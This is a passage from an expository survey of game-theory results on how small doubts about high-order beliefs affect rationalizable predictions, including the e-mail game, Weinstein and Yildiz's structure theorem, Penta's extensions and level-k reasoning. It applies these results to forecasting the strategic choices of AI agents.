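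Dekel and colleagues also prove that the actions a type keeps after k rounds depend only on its first k orders of belief. In round 1, a type keeps an action if it is best against something the others might do, so only the type's own beliefs about payoffs matter. What it keeps in round 2 also depends on which actions the others kept in round 1, and therefore on what it thinks their first-order beliefs are. Each further round adds one more order of belief.

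### The structure theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem covers games with finitely many players and actions that meet the richness condition. It starts from a finite type, which is one that belongs to a model with finitely many types and payoff states. Common knowledge of a single payoff table is the simplest case. Let a be any rationalizable action of that type. Then for every number k, and for any margin of error however small, there is another type with two properties:

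- Its first k orders of belief match those of the original type to within the margin.
- Its only rationalizable action is a.

Action a is also the only rationalizable action for every type close enough to the new one, so the result does not depend on one exact belief.

The proof generalizes the e-mail game, and the attack game shows how it works even without lost messages. Suppose we want a player who must attack although it is certain that θ is 2/5. We start with a player who is certain that θ is 6/5 and so must attack, because attacking is strictly dominant. Next we take a player who is certain that θ is 2/5 and that the other player is certain of 6/5. It expects an attack, so it must attack, and its first-order belief is the one it would have under common knowledge of 2/5. Then we take a player who is certain that θ is 2/5 and that the other player is of the kind just described. It must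 attack too, and its first two orders of belief match those under common knowledge of 2/5. Each repetition makes one more order match. Starting with a player who is certain of −2/5 produces a chain in which everyone must refrain.

For a general game, suppose action a is the only best response to a belief p, which gives probability p(θ, b) to each pair of a payoff state θ and a choice b by the other player. We build a new type that gives the same probability p(θ, b) to θ together with the other player being certain that b is strictly dominant. This leaves beliefs about the payoff state unchanged, but the other player's type now determines their action. The new type must therefore hold belief p about actions, so it can only choose a. The next step replaces the types certain of dominance with these new types, which makes beliefs match at one more order, and the argument continues by induction.

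This requires action a to be strictly better than the alternatives at each step. If a ties with another action, Weinstein and Yildiz first break the tie by giving a tiny probability to the payoff state in which a is strictly dominant. That is why the theorem guarantees only that the beliefs are almost the same.

The players in these chains are badly wrong about each other, but the result does not depend on that. The players in the e-mail game make no such mistake. They have a common prior, meaning that they start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since observed. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that the nearby types can always come from a finite model with a common prior. They use Barton Lipman's result that a common prior puts almost no restriction on any finite number of orders of belief.

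### One answer almost everywhere, and no way to know which

*Generic Uniqueness of Rationalizable Actions* (Yildiz, 2004) proves a corollary of the theorem: under richness, the types with exactly one rationalizable action form an open and dense set. "Open" means that if an agent's type is in the set, measuring finitely many orders of its beliefs precisely enough would establish that and reveal the action. "Dense" means that no such measurement, however precise, can rule out that the agent's type is in the set. Types with several rationalizable actions lie only on the boundaries between regions where different actions are uniquely rationalizable. For example, common knowledge that θ is 2/5 lies on the boundary between types that must attack and types that must refrain.

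So a player with many rationalizable actions is a borderline case, and in nearly every situation rationality and common belief in rationality already determine what happens. But the forecaster cannot tell which side of the boundary the agent is on. Even if the agent's first twenty orders of belief agree with common knowledge of 2/5, a fuller description of its beliefs might well lead to a single action. That action could be either one, and checking a twenty-first order would not show which.

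"Nearly every" can also mislead, because Weinstein and Yildiz warn that an open and dense set need not have high probability. For example, one can put an interval of length 1/2000 around one fraction between 0 and 1, an interval half as long around another, and so on through all the fractions. The intervals form an open and dense set, but together they cover at most a thousandth of the line between 0 and 1.

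Different natural kinds of doubt about payoffs can support opposite predictions. Carlsson and van Damme studied the attack game when each player sees θ with a small private error. As long as there is some error, a player who sees a number below 1/2 must refrain and one who sees a number above 1/2 must attack. They took this as a reason to predict refraining when θ is 2/5. But Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin found that the dividing line moves if the players also share a public signal about θ. Depending on the signal, the line can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, even when the private errors are tiny. The public signal can therefore determine whether players who see 2/5 must refrain or attack.

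Yildiz analyzes a harder case, a version of Matching Pennies. Player 1 wants to choose the same action as player 2, and player 2 wants to choose a different one. The possible values of θ lie on a fine grid, and each player is nearly sure that it has seen θ correctly and that the other has seen the value one step lower. At the bottom of the grid, each player has a strictly dominant action, and the deletion proceeds upward from there one step at a time.

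| Value seen (grid step) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's only rationalizable action | B | A | A | B | B | A | A | B |
| Player 2's only rationalizable action | A | A | B | B | A | A | B | B |

Each player has exactly one rationalizable action at every step of the grid, but that action changes every two steps. A forecaster who knows what a player saw only to within a few steps therefore learns nothing about which action it will choose. A finer grid doesn't help, because the action then changes with even smaller differences in what the player saw.

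### What a forecaster can still exclude

When several actions are rationalizable, theorists usually narrow them down with a refinement, a rule that selects among the rationalizable outcomes. Nash equilibrium is one refinement, and there are many stricter versions. In the attack game with θ at 2/5, a forecaster who expects players to settle on the equilibrium that is better for both will predict an attack. Another forecaster may prefer the risk-dominant equilibrium, in which each player's action is best against an opponent who is equally likely to attack or refrain. Against such an opponent, attacking has an average payoff of −1/10, so this forecaster predicts that both refrain.

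Weinstein and Yildiz call a prediction robust if, for some finite k, it stays true when the forecaster applies the same refinement to all players whose first k orders of belief are close enough to those assumed. They prove that a prediction from an equilibrium refinement is robust exactly when it holds for every rationalizable strategy, so a refinement adds no robust predictions beyond those that deletion already gives. The result holds because each rationalizable action is the only rationalizable action for some nearby type, and any refinement that gives an answer must select that action for that type. Both predictions in the attack game fail this test, because the two versions of the e-mail game contain players who must do the opposite.

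The deletions themselves are robust to doubts at higher orders of belief. If k rounds of deletion remove an action for one type, they also remove it for every other type with the same first k orders of belief, whatever that type believes at higher orders. In the opening game, bottom is deleted in the second round, so an agent that is certain of the payoff table, and certain that its opponent is too, will not play bottom, whatever doubts it has at the third order or higher.

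Small errors in the observed orders don't change the prediction either. Suppose the agent is sure of its own payoffs but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the opponent has different payoffs and would therefore play right. Bottom becomes a best response only when the probability of right reaches 4/11, or about 36 per cent, so the agent still avoids it.

In a game with finitely many actions and known payoffs, deletion ends after a limited number of rounds, because each round before the last must remove at least one action. The guessing game with whole numbers from 1 to 10 takes five rounds. A forecaster who has established five orders of belief about the game's payoffs can therefore predict that everyone chooses 1, and beliefs at higher orders cannot change that prediction.

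A forecaster who knows fewer orders of a player's beliefs can exclude fewer actions. In *Finite-Order Implications of Any Equilibrium*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2004) imagine a researcher who knows which equilibrium the players follow but only the first k orders of a player's beliefs. The researcher can exclude every action that the first k rounds of elimination remove for that player. If no ties arise, the researcher can exclude nothing else, because each remaining action is one that some type with the same first k orders takes in that equilibrium. In the guessing game, a researcher who knows three orders can exclude 4 to 10 but not 1, 2 or 3.

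These are the same numbers that survived when an agent was rational, believed the others were rational, and believed that the others believed this about their opponents. The results match because, as Weinstein and Yildiz point out, knowing the equilibrium and k orders of belief about payoffs leaves the same possibilities, apart from ties, as knowing the payoffs completely and assuming only a limited depth of belief in rationality. So a prediction that is fragile to doubts about payoffs at high orders of belief is just as fragile if the agents stop reasoning early.

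The result extends to games in which each player chooses from an interval and payoffs are strictly concave, and it applies to competing firms. In the three-firm market without costs, checking orders of belief beyond the first does not help the forecaster, because it rules out no output from 0 to 1/2.

The structure theorem is easily confused with a simpler point, familiar from the dispute over ultimatum bargaining, that any action is rational if the payoffs can be anything. That point follows directly from the richness condition and eliminates every prediction, including the one about bottom, by changing what the agent itself wants, or its first-order belief. The structure theorem leaves that belief, and as many higher-order beliefs as one likes, almost unchanged, so it can only select among actions that were already rationalizable. Inferring something from a choice when the payoffs are completely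 unknown is a separate problem.

### When beliefs count as close

The negative half of the result depends on a loose definition of closeness. Two types count as close if their beliefs nearly agree up to a high order, even if they disagree completely beyond it. Critics have objected that this definition treats agents in very different situations as close.

One objection is based on the probabilities players assign before observing anything. In 1997, Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris proposed that a game should count as nearby only if this common prior gives high probability to the original payoffs. In the e-mail game that probability is only 1/2, so the game does not count as nearby.

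With this requirement, the prediction of refraining survives small doubts about payoffs. *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability* (Gossner and Veiel, 2026) describes a version of the e-mail game in which the unusual payoff state has a small prior probability ε. Each player in the chain then assigns the preceding one a probability of 1/(2 − ε), just above 1/2. In the attack game with θ at 2/5, a player refrains whenever it thinks the other will refrain with probability above 2/5, so refraining still spreads along this chain. Attacking requires a probability of 3/5 that the other will attack, so it can spread this way only if ε is at least 1/3. More generally, Weinstein and Yildiz report that Kajii and Morris's approach allows a nearby game in which everyone refrains but none in which everyone attacks.

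Weinstein and Yildiz accept this for situations that really have an earlier stage with known probabilities, and they use an example to show how much it would help. Suppose a forecaster gives probability 0.8 to common knowledge of 2/5 and 0.1 to each version of the e-mail game, then observes that player 2's beliefs agree with common knowledge through twenty orders. In each e-mail game, that happens less than once in a million times. The forecaster should then put the chance of being in either e-mail game at about one in four million, and can safely apply a refinement.

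Weinstein and Yildiz reply that most situations have no such earlier stage. Players have beliefs, and the theorist invents a prior to describe them. To know the prior probability of the stated payoffs, the forecaster would have to know the whole infinite list of beliefs that the prior was meant to summarize. Which view fits an AI agent depends on where the doubt about payoffs comes from. If an experimenter draws the payoff table by lottery and tells the agents the odds, there is an earlier stage, and Kajii and Morris's notion fits. When the doubt is about what goals another company's agent was trained to pursue, no one has announced any odds, so Weinstein and Yildiz's reply is stronger.

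*Topologies on types* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2006) raises a different objection, based on behavior. It uses an e-mail game in which two players decide whether to invest. Not investing gives a payoff of 0. Investing gives 1 if the payoff state is good and both invest, and −2 otherwise. If it is common knowledge that the state is good, investing is rational for a player who expects the other to invest. But for every player along the e-mail chain, investing loses more than half a point on average, even in the best case. This loss does not shrink toward zero for players farther along the chain, even though their beliefs match common knowledge to as high an order as one likes.

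Dekel and colleagues therefore count two types as close only if, for every action in every game, the smallest payoff loss at which the action becomes acceptable is nearly the same for both. On this measure, the players in the e-mail chain do not approach common knowledge, however many messages they exchange. Generic uniqueness also fails, because if each of two actions is strictly better than the alternatives under some belief a type may hold, both remain rationalizable for all types near it. This happens when it is common knowledge that θ is 2/5, since attacking beats refraining by 2/5 if the other player attacks, and refraining beats attacking by 3/5 if the other player refrains.

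Weinstein and Yildiz regard this approach as complementary to theirs. Measuring types as close when they behave alike can show how precisely a forecaster would need to observe beliefs to predict behavior, but it doesn't make that precision available. *Uniform topologies on types*, by Chen, Di Tillio, Faingold and colleagues, shows that the requirement is demanding, since types approach a finite type in behavior only if their beliefs approach it uniformly, at all orders together. A well-known positive result by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet has a similar limit. They proved that an equilibrium remains approximately an equilibrium if everyone gives the original payoffs a high probability, gives a high probability to everyone doing so, and so on without end. Weinstein and Yildiz note that nobody can check this condition either without the whole list of beliefs.

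The objection shows that distant doubts matter only if agents really have them, and it seems unlikely that any person or language model has a definite twentieth-order belief. But this doesn't make the prediction much more reliable. If an agent's beliefs stop after three or four orders, something else has to decide between the remaining actions, and the assumption of common knowledge was only a guess about what that would be.

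Even under the stricter notions, small doubts about payoffs can overturn an equilibrium. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) considers two players who cannot tell which of two equally likely payoff states holds. In one state both earn 1 by choosing the same action, and in the other they earn 1 by choosing different actions. Every pair of choices pays 1/2 on average, so there are infinitely many equilibria. The paper then adds a rare third state and a chain of private observations like the one in the e-mail game. The players still share a prior, and each still thinks the two original states are almost equally likely, but only one equilibrium is left. In it, the players make the right combination of choices in both original states and earn 1 because their observations are linked, which does not happen in any equilibrium of the original game.

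Some predictions survive on this stricter view. Morris and Ui's condition for survival uses a potential function, a single function of everyone's actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone switches. In games where everyone knows the payoffs, if just one equilibrium maximizes this function, that equilibrium is robust in Kajii and Morris's sense. In the attack game with θ at 2/5, the function is 0 if both refrain, −3/5 if one attacks alone and −1/5 if both attack. It is highest when both refrain, so the condition again favors refraining.

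## Choosing assumptions that restore a testable prediction

Under the structure theorem, a forecaster can rule out only what deletion rules out, which in the attack game is nothing. A stronger prediction needs further assumptions. The theorem allows agents to have any payoffs, to expect anything of each other that rationality permits, and to reason without limit. Evidence against any of these possibilities can narrow the prediction again. But if the narrower prediction fails, the added assumption might be what was wrong, so it helps if the forecaster can check that assumption separately.

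### Excluding payoff states

In the attack game, the forecaster believes that θ is 2/5 but has so far allowed for the possibility that it is −2/5, where refraining is strictly dominant, or 6/5, where attacking is strictly dominant.

Suppose the forecaster can exclude θ = 6/5. A lone attacker gets θ − 1, which is then negative in every remaining state, so a player who expects the other to refrain should refrain too, whatever it believes about θ or the other's beliefs. "Both refrain" is now an equilibrium for all possible types, and no distant doubt can overturn it. The prediction that both attack is still fragile, because the chain of doubts that starts from θ = −2/5 still leads to players who must refrain.

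Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, gives a general way to find the actions that such chains can reach. It builds up a set of actions for each player:

- Start with every action that is strictly dominant in some payoff state the forecaster still allows.
- Add every action that is the only best response to some belief about the payoff state and the others' actions, provided the belief gives probability 1 to actions already in the others' sets.
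- Repeat until nothing new appears.

If a finite type has a rationalizable action in the player's set, and can justify it while expecting the others to choose only from their sets, then some type with almost the same beliefs has that action as its only rationalizable one. Under richness, every action is in its player's set from the start, so the result is the structure theorem.

In the attack game, the set depends on which values of θ remain.

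| Values of θ allowed | Actions in Penta's set | Prediction for θ = 2/5 that survives |
|---|---|---|
| −2/5, 2/5 and 6/5 | attack, refrain | neither |
| −2/5 and 2/5 | refrain | both refrain |
| 2/5 and 6/5 | attack | both attack |
| 2/5 only | none | either |

The last row covers common knowledge. *On the Structure of Rationalizability for Arbitrary Spaces of Uncertainty* (Penta, 2009), a working-paper version of the same study, notes that the theorem is vacuous if it is common knowledge that no action is dominant.

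Penta's theorem identifies predictions that fail. *Robust refinement of rationalizability with arbitrary payoff uncertainty* (Chen, Takahashi and Xiong, 2022) characterizes the refinements that survive under any common-knowledge restriction on payoffs and derives a new family of robust refinements for finite games. Its test of robustness is upper hemicontinuity, which roughly means that if a rule permits an action for types arbitrarily close to a given type, it must also permit that action for the type itself. Once 6/5 is excluded, the rule "always refrain" passes because it selects the same action for every type. A rule that selects only attacking when θ is commonly known to be 2/5 fails because some types arbitrarily close to that one must refrain.

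### Why excluding strange payoffs may not be enough

Choosing assumptions that restore a testable prediction is usually harder than it is in the attack game. In Penta's main example, two people each propose a quantity of a public good, choosing 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, and an authority provides the average. Both want the quantity provided to be as close as possible to θ, which is one of the same five numbers, and each loses the square of the distance. The natural prediction is that when both know θ, both propose θ.

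Proposing 0 is strictly dominant if θ is 0, and proposing 1 is strictly dominant if θ is 1. No other proposal is dominant in any state, so richness fails. But if a player is certain that θ is 1/2 and thinks the other will propose 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its best proposal is 1 − p. Each of the five proposals is therefore the only best response for some p, so Penta's set contains all five after one step, and the natural prediction fails. When θ is 1/2, all five proposals are rationalizable, and each is the only rationalizable proposal for some nearby type.

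Everyone in this example has normal preferences and understands the rules. The only doubts are about which of five ordinary quantities is best. Excluding θ = 0 wouldn't help either. A player certain that θ is 1/4 and that the other will propose 1 does worse by proposing anything above 0, so 0 returns to the set, and the other proposals then return too.

A forecaster who knows the rules can exclude some payoff states without knowing anything about the players' preferences over quantities. For example, proposing 1/2 can never be strictly dominant for a player who cares only about the final quantity. If the other player proposes 1/4, proposing 1/2 gives 3/8 and proposing 3/4 gives 1/2, so strict dominance would require the player to prefer 3/8 to 1/2. If the other player proposes 1/2, proposing 1/2 gives 1/2 and proposing 1/4 gives 3/8, so it would also require the player to prefer 1/2 to 3/8.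 The richness condition therefore requires doubt about the rules or about whether players care only about the final quantity. Penta accepts that there is no reason for such doubts in many applications, but the public-good example shows that ruling them out may gain the forecaster nothing.

Penta also gives a general condition under which this happens. Each player needs only two actions that are each dominant in some state. There must also be one state, the same for all players, in which every action is the only best response to some mixture of the other players' two dominant actions. The condition often holds in games where players want to move in the same direction, such as when each invests more if the others do.

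A suspicion that the opponent follows a fixed script can also be enough to undermine a prediction. Penta considers an auction in which two bidders each see one number, the object is worth the sum of the two numbers, and the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. In the symmetric equilibrium, each bids twice its own number. There are many other equilibria, including one in which the first bidder bids three times its number and the second bids one and a half times its own. If the forecaster allows for opponents committed to a particular bid, even if only to bids that occur in some equilibrium, then every equilibrium bid is the only rationalizable bid for some nearby type. This doubt is realistic for AI agents, since a bidder can easily suspect that it faces a simple program.

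### What would justify an exclusion

Excluding a payoff state requires every player to be certain that it is false, certain that the others are certain, and so on. If the agents in the attack game are certain only through ten orders that θ is not 6/5, a chain can still start at the eleventh order. The forecaster has replaced common knowledge of one payoff table with common knowledge that one entry has an upper limit. The new assumption is easier to believe but no easier to check in full.

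The design of an environment can provide good evidence of this kind. Suppose two agents share an account, moving money out of it requires both signatures, and each agent that signs is charged a small fee. An agent that signs alone loses the fee and gains nothing. If agents care only about the money and the fee, the forecast that neither signs is therefore safe in the same way as "both refrain". To support it, the forecaster should show that both agents received the same rules, and that neither signs when a program truthfully tells it that the other's signature is unavailable. The assumption would fail if an agent had been trained to sign every document it was given, or even if it only suspected that its partner had been.

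Sometimes the forecaster can't exclude a state but can argue that everyone thinks it improbable, thinks it probable that everyone else does, and so on at every order. *Robust rationalizability under almost common certainty of payoffs*, by Morris, Takahashi and Tercieux, shows that strictly rationalizable actions remain rationalizable under this almost common certainty. These are, roughly, actions that survive even if each must be the only best response to some belief about the other players' surviving actions. Both actions in the attack game qualify, so either one remains rationalizable for an agent whose beliefs are close to those the forecaster assumed. A weakly dominant action, however, can stop being rationalizable for some type with almost common certainty of the payoffs, as an example in the paper shows.

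### Using the shape of payoffs

If actions are numbers and payoffs vary smoothly with them, the forecaster may know much more about payoffs than which states to exclude. Weinstein and Yildiz show how much this knowledge helps in interval games with strictly concave payoffs. Their forecaster again knows the equilibrium and a player's first k orders of belief, but the result no longer requires the richness condition.

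The forecaster can find exactly the actions that can't be excluded by starting with every action that some type takes in the equilibrium, then finding best responses k times, each time to the actions from the previous round, allowing any correlation. Only the starting set depends on which payoffs are possible, so restricting payoffs helps only if it still excludes more actions after the k rounds.

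When many firms compete, even slight uncertainty at high orders of belief undoes the equilibrium prediction. In an example with five firms and no production costs, the price is θ minus total output. If θ is 1, each firm produces 1/6 in equilibrium. The firms know that θ is 1, know that the others know it, and so on for any finite number of levels we choose. Beyond that, it is common knowledge only that θ lies between 0.998 and 1.002. A firm that thinks θ is 1.002 and expects each rival to produce 1/6 produces 0.001 more than 1/6. A firm that is certain θ is 1 but expects all four rivals to produce that extra 0.001 cuts its own output by 0.002. A firm that expects all four rivals to make that cut raises its output by 0.004. The possible deviation doubles at each step, and after nine steps the possible outputs range from 0 to 1/2, the monopoly level.

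Weinstein and Yildiz prove that, for a broad class of demand curves with constant production costs and enough firms, a forecaster who knows the equilibrium and the tiny range of possible payoffs still cannot rule out any output up to the monopoly level. Profit maximization alone rules out higher outputs, so the extra assumptions do not narrow the prediction.

Adding firms is a problem here because demand stays the same. Weinstein and Yildiz point to work by Börgers and Janssen in which the number of consumers grows with the number of firms. In that setting, if the usual back-and-forth adjustment of price and supply is stable, deletion leads to a single outcome and distant beliefs stop mattering. For instance, suppose the price is 1 − Q/n when n firms produce Q in total, and each firm's cost is the square of its output. If each rival changes its output by at most some amount, a firm's best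 output changes by less than half that amount, however many firms there are.

### When distant beliefs lose their influence

By the same calculation, higher-order beliefs have less effect when best responses react weakly. In the two-firm market, each round of elimination halved the range of possible outputs and required one more order of belief about θ. Each further order the forecaster checks therefore halves how much the remaining beliefs can change the firms' outputs.

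More generally, suppose that a player's best response moves by at most λ when the others' actions each move by at most 1, with λ below 1. If the actions lie in an interval of width D, then in these examples

largest effect of all beliefs above order k ≤ D × λᵏ.

For the two firms, knowing five orders of beliefs determines output to within 1/32. In the guessing game from 0 to 100 with squared losses, λ is two thirds, so knowing five orders determines the answer only to within about 13. In earlier work, Weinstein and Yildiz proved more generally that, under what they call a global stability condition, the influence of higher-order beliefs on every equilibrium decreases exponentially as the order rises.

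This is the most useful kind of assumption for a forecaster with limited access to beliefs, because it gives a margin of error without requiring beliefs to match the model at every order. In the duopoly, knowing three orders of beliefs leaves the forecast uncertain by 1/8, and a choice outside that range is evidence against the assumptions.

Best responses need to be checked away from the predicted outcome as well as near it. Weinstein and Yildiz give an example in which two players choose numbers from 0 to 1, and each gets θ times the product of the two choices, minus a third of the cube of their own choice. If θ is 1, the best response to a choice of a is √a. Near 1, the best response moves only about half as much as a does, so small deviations shrink and both choosing 1 looks stable. But both choosing 0 is also an equilibrium, and near 0 a small change in a causes a much larger change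 in the best response. Weinstein and Yildiz construct an equilibrium in which players choose 1 when θ is common knowledge but 0 when they know it only up to some finite order, however high.

A forecaster can measure how strongly an AI agent reacts to others' output by pairing it with programs whose outputs the agent knows in advance. If the agent cuts its output by about 0.05 whenever the programs' total output rises by 0.1, across the whole range, it behaves as the duopoly calculation assumes. The calculation also requires the agent's opponents to react this way, and the agents must have grounds to believe that they all do. The scoring rule matters too, as in the guessing games. If it uses a pass mark or a prize for the winner instead of a squared penalty, a small change in expectations can produce a large jump in the best choice.

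### Restricting what the agent expects

High-order doubts can affect an agent's choice only by changing what it expects others to do or what it thinks the outcomes are worth. A forecaster who can establish these beliefs directly doesn't need to know where they came from. This approach restricts players' first-order beliefs, which here cover the others' actions as well as payoffs. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, trace it to Battigalli's 1999 work, which Battigalli and Siniscalchi elaborated in 2003.

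As in the usual deletion procedure, an action survives a round only if it is a best response to a belief that gives probability 1 to the others' surviving actions, but that belief must now also satisfy the restriction. Battigalli and Siniscalchi used such a restriction in their auction, assuming that every bidder expects any positive bid to have some chance of winning.

In the five-firm market, suppose the forecaster establishes that a firm is certain θ is 1 and expects its four rivals to produce between 0.6 and 0.7 in total. Its best output is then between 0.15 and 0.2. This forecast relies only on that firm's payoffs, expectations and rationality. It holds whatever the firm thinks its rivals believe about θ, as long as the firm still expects their total output to be in that range. Restricting payoffs to within a fifth of a percent gave a range ten times as wide.

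To use the restriction in later rounds, the forecaster must also assume that players know it applies to the others, and this can produce a contradiction. In the opening game, suppose we require the agent to give its opponent's action *right* a probability of at least 1/2. *Right* is never a best response, so the first round deletes it, and the agent must then give it a probability of zero. No belief satisfies both requirements, so the second round deletes all the agent's actions. This happens because the agent can't give *right* the required probability and also believe that its opponent is rational, not because the agent is irrational.

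A strong enough restriction on what agents expect comes close to assuming the answer. When θ is 2/5 in the attack game, an agent should attack if it thinks the other will attack with probability above 3/5, so a forecaster who assumes that both agents think this has nearly assumed that both attack. This is less of a problem if there is independent evidence of what an agent expects. For example, the experimenter can pair the agent with a program that attacks 70 per cent of the time, tell the agent so, and check in other games that it acts on probabilities it is told. If the agent still doesn't attack, its expectations are much less likely to be the reason. Asking an agent for its forecast gives weaker evidence, because a language model may state one probability and choose as if it held another.

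### Allowing for limits on reasoning

The structure theorem also assumes that players have infinitely many orders of beliefs and that everyone is certain of this about everyone else. *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) relaxes this assumption by allowing a player to have beliefs up to some order k and none beyond it. A player with only first-order beliefs acts as if its opponent might do anything.

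One of their examples is the attack game, with investing in place of attacking. The state θ is either 2 or −1, and a player assigns probability p to θ = 2. If it expects the other to attack, it should attack when p is above 1/3. If it expects the other to refrain, it should attack only when p is above 2/3. So for a player with only first-order beliefs, both actions are rationalizable when p is 1/2, and also when p is 0.49 or 0.51. The player has no higher-order beliefs in which a hidden doubt could rule out either action.

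Suppose a player with two orders of belief, also with p equal to 1/2, is certain that the other player is of the kind just described. It may expect either action from that player, so both actions remain rationalizable for it and for every type close to it. Repeating this step produces players with any finite number of orders of belief, players who reason without limit but believe that their opponents don't, and players who suspect such a limit only at some high order m. All of them still have two rationalizable actions after a small change in their beliefs, whereas under the standard assumption the smallest doubt could leave only one.

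This makes robust refinements possible again. Heifetz and Kets show that for every m there are models in which everyone reasons without limit, mutual belief in this holds through m orders, and every strict equilibrium is robust. An equilibrium is strict if each player would do worse by taking any other action. If θ is commonly known to be 2/5 and the reasoning limits are of this kind, "both attack" and "both refrain" are each robust. But robustness gives no basis for choosing between them, so the forecaster needs another reason, such as a convention the agents have learned. Carlsson and van Damme's argument for refraining no longer settles the choice, because as the players' private errors about θ shrink, both actions become robustly rationalizable for players who see any number between 0 and 1.

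The result helps only if the forecaster can observe enough orders of the agent's beliefs. The definition of robustness requires that some finite number of observed orders be sufficient, and that number must be higher than the order at which the suspicion of limited reasoning appears. A forecaster who has checked ten orders might detect a suspicion that appears at the third. But if it first appears at the thirtieth, the forecaster can't tell the agent from one in the standard theory, to which the structure theorem applies.

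Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information*, keep the infinite orders of belief but let confidence in rationality weaken. Players assign one probability to the others being rational, another to the others believing in rationality, and so on. The sensitivity to doubts at high orders of belief remains if these probabilities stay above some threshold, and disappears if they eventually fall low enough.

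The attack game with θ at 2/5 shows why. A chain of doubts that starts from 6/5 works by making each player certain that the next one must attack. If a player gives only probability λ to the next one being rational, it can be sure only that the chance of an attack is at least λ, so it is forced to attack only if λ is above 3/5. In a chain that leads to refraining, λ needs to be above only 2/5. Suppose confidence starts at 0.9 and falls by a tenth of its value with each further order, to 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and then 0.59. The fifth value is below 3/5, so no chain of five or more steps can force an attack, but chains of up to eight steps can force players to refrain.

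A forecaster who relies on this assumption needs evidence that the agent doubts others' rationality, and that its doubts grow as the chain of reasoning about others gets longer. To test a language model, the forecaster could describe opponents of varying competence and check whether the model gives up strategies that depend on long chains of good reasoning by others. It would also help to know that the model has seen other models make mistakes in such games.

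### The cost of an unknown starting point

Assuming limited reasoning can also remove predictions. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player follows a simple rule called an anchor, and each higher level best responds to the level below. The model gives sharp predictions once someone specifies the anchor. In the opening game, suppose level 0 chooses each strategy with equal probability. A level-1 agent then chooses middle, which has an average payoff of 5/3, compared with 4/3 for the other rows. A level-1 opponent chooses left, so a level-2 agent chooses top. A level-2 opponent chooses centre, so a level-3 agent chooses middle again.

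Liu and Ziegler study what follows from only the idea common to such models, that players believe their opponents are at lower levels than they are. They call the resulting solution downward rationalizability. Each player's level is part of its private information, and players can otherwise reason to any depth. They prove that if the anchor is unrestricted, the possible actions are exactly those that are a best response to some belief, even for players at very high levels.

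So a forecaster who knows that an agent is at level 5 but doesn't know the anchor can exclude only the choices that rationality alone excludes. In the opening game, the forecaster can no longer predict that the agent will not choose bottom, because the agent may think that its opponent is at level 0 and that level-0 opponents play right. The forecaster can make this prediction again if they know the agent thinks that level 0 chooses at random. No opponent above level 0 plays right, so the agent can give right a probability of at most 1/3, and bottom is a rational choice only if that probability is at least 4/11.

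Liu and Ziegler call this essentially an impossibility result for experimenters. It also affects how we should read estimates of a language model's reasoning depth. A model whose choices fit level 2 may be unable to take a third step, or it may be able to but predict that its opponents will stop after one. A forecaster can expect the same behavior against any opponent in the first case, but should expect it to change with different opponents in the second.

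An experimenter can test whether an agent's level reflects a limit on its reasoning or a belief about its opponent by changing only the description of the opponent. If the agent moves from level-2 to level-3 choices when told that it faces a strong reasoner, a fixed limit at level 2 can't explain its earlier play. If its choices don't change, the agent may have reached its limit, or it may not have believed the description. The anchor is easier to control, because the experimenter can use a program that picks its action at random, tell the agent so, and first check that the agent chooses middle against it.

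## Handling plans that unfold over time

In the markets and the attack game, each player made a single choice. An AI agent working on a long task makes many choices and sees some of what others do between them, so a prediction about it concerns a whole plan. If a player sees something it was certain would not happen, its earlier beliefs no longer determine what it does next.

### Counting plans

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma three times, and each sees both moves after every round. An agent can face one situation in round 1, four in round 2 (one for each pair of earlier moves) and sixteen in round 3. A full plan specifies whether to cooperate or defect in each of these 21 situations, so there are 2²¹, or 2,097,152, possible plans.

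Many plans differ only in situations that the plans themselves prevent. An agent that cooperates in round 1 will never face a record in which it defected in that round, so its plan for that case makes no difference. *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2013) calls two plans equivalent if they lead to the same play against everything the others could do. Once we merge equivalent plans, only the opponent's past moves matter, which leaves one situation in round 1, two in round 2 and four in round 3. With two choices in each of these seven situations, there are 2⁷, or 128, different plans.

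Merging keeps the number of different plans small only when there are few rounds. With ten rounds, merging reduces the number of situations from 349,525 to 1,023, but the number of plans still has 308 digits.

### Richness when some situations never arise

No plan in the three-round game can be strictly dominant, so the richness condition behind the structure theorem fails. For example, tit-for-tat cooperates in round 1 and then copies the opponent's last move. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it makes the same moves as the plan that always cooperates. The two plans therefore earn the same in every payoff state, and neither can strictly dominate the other. Merging equivalent plans doesn't help, because these two aren't equivalent. They make different moves after an opponent defects.

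Chen (2012), in *A structure theorem for rationalizability in the normal form of dynamic games*, shows that the theorem holds for finite games with several stages, assuming only that every payoff function over the game's endings is possible. Chen keeps the earlier definition of rationalizability, which applies to a plan as a whole before play begins. A plan can meet this definition even if it prescribes something foolish in a situation the player is certain will not arise.

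*Higher Order Uncertainty and Information* (Penta, 2012) requires a plan to remain a best response in every situation that the plan does not rule out, given what the player believes on reaching that situation. Its richness condition is that every plan is conditionally dominant in some payoff state, meaning that following the plan is better than departing from it in every situation the plan can lead to. For tit-for-tat, this could be a state in which the player receives one point for every round they do what tit-for-tat prescribes, so that any departure loses a point they can never recover. Under this condition too, a small change in beliefs can make any surviving plan the only one that survives.

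Penta's test excludes more than Chen's only if players have information about payoffs that they never stop believing. If a surprised player can change its mind about every payoff, including its own, the two tests give the same answer.

### Any average payoff in a repeated game

Weinstein and Yildiz extend these results to games without a last round, provided that payoffs in the distant future count for very little. Their main theorem applies to any Nash equilibrium of a game whose payoffs everyone knows. However many orders of belief the forecaster checks, some possible players have almost the same beliefs at those orders as the players in that game, but have the equilibrium plan as their only rationalizable plan. They are also nearly certain that play will follow the equilibrium.

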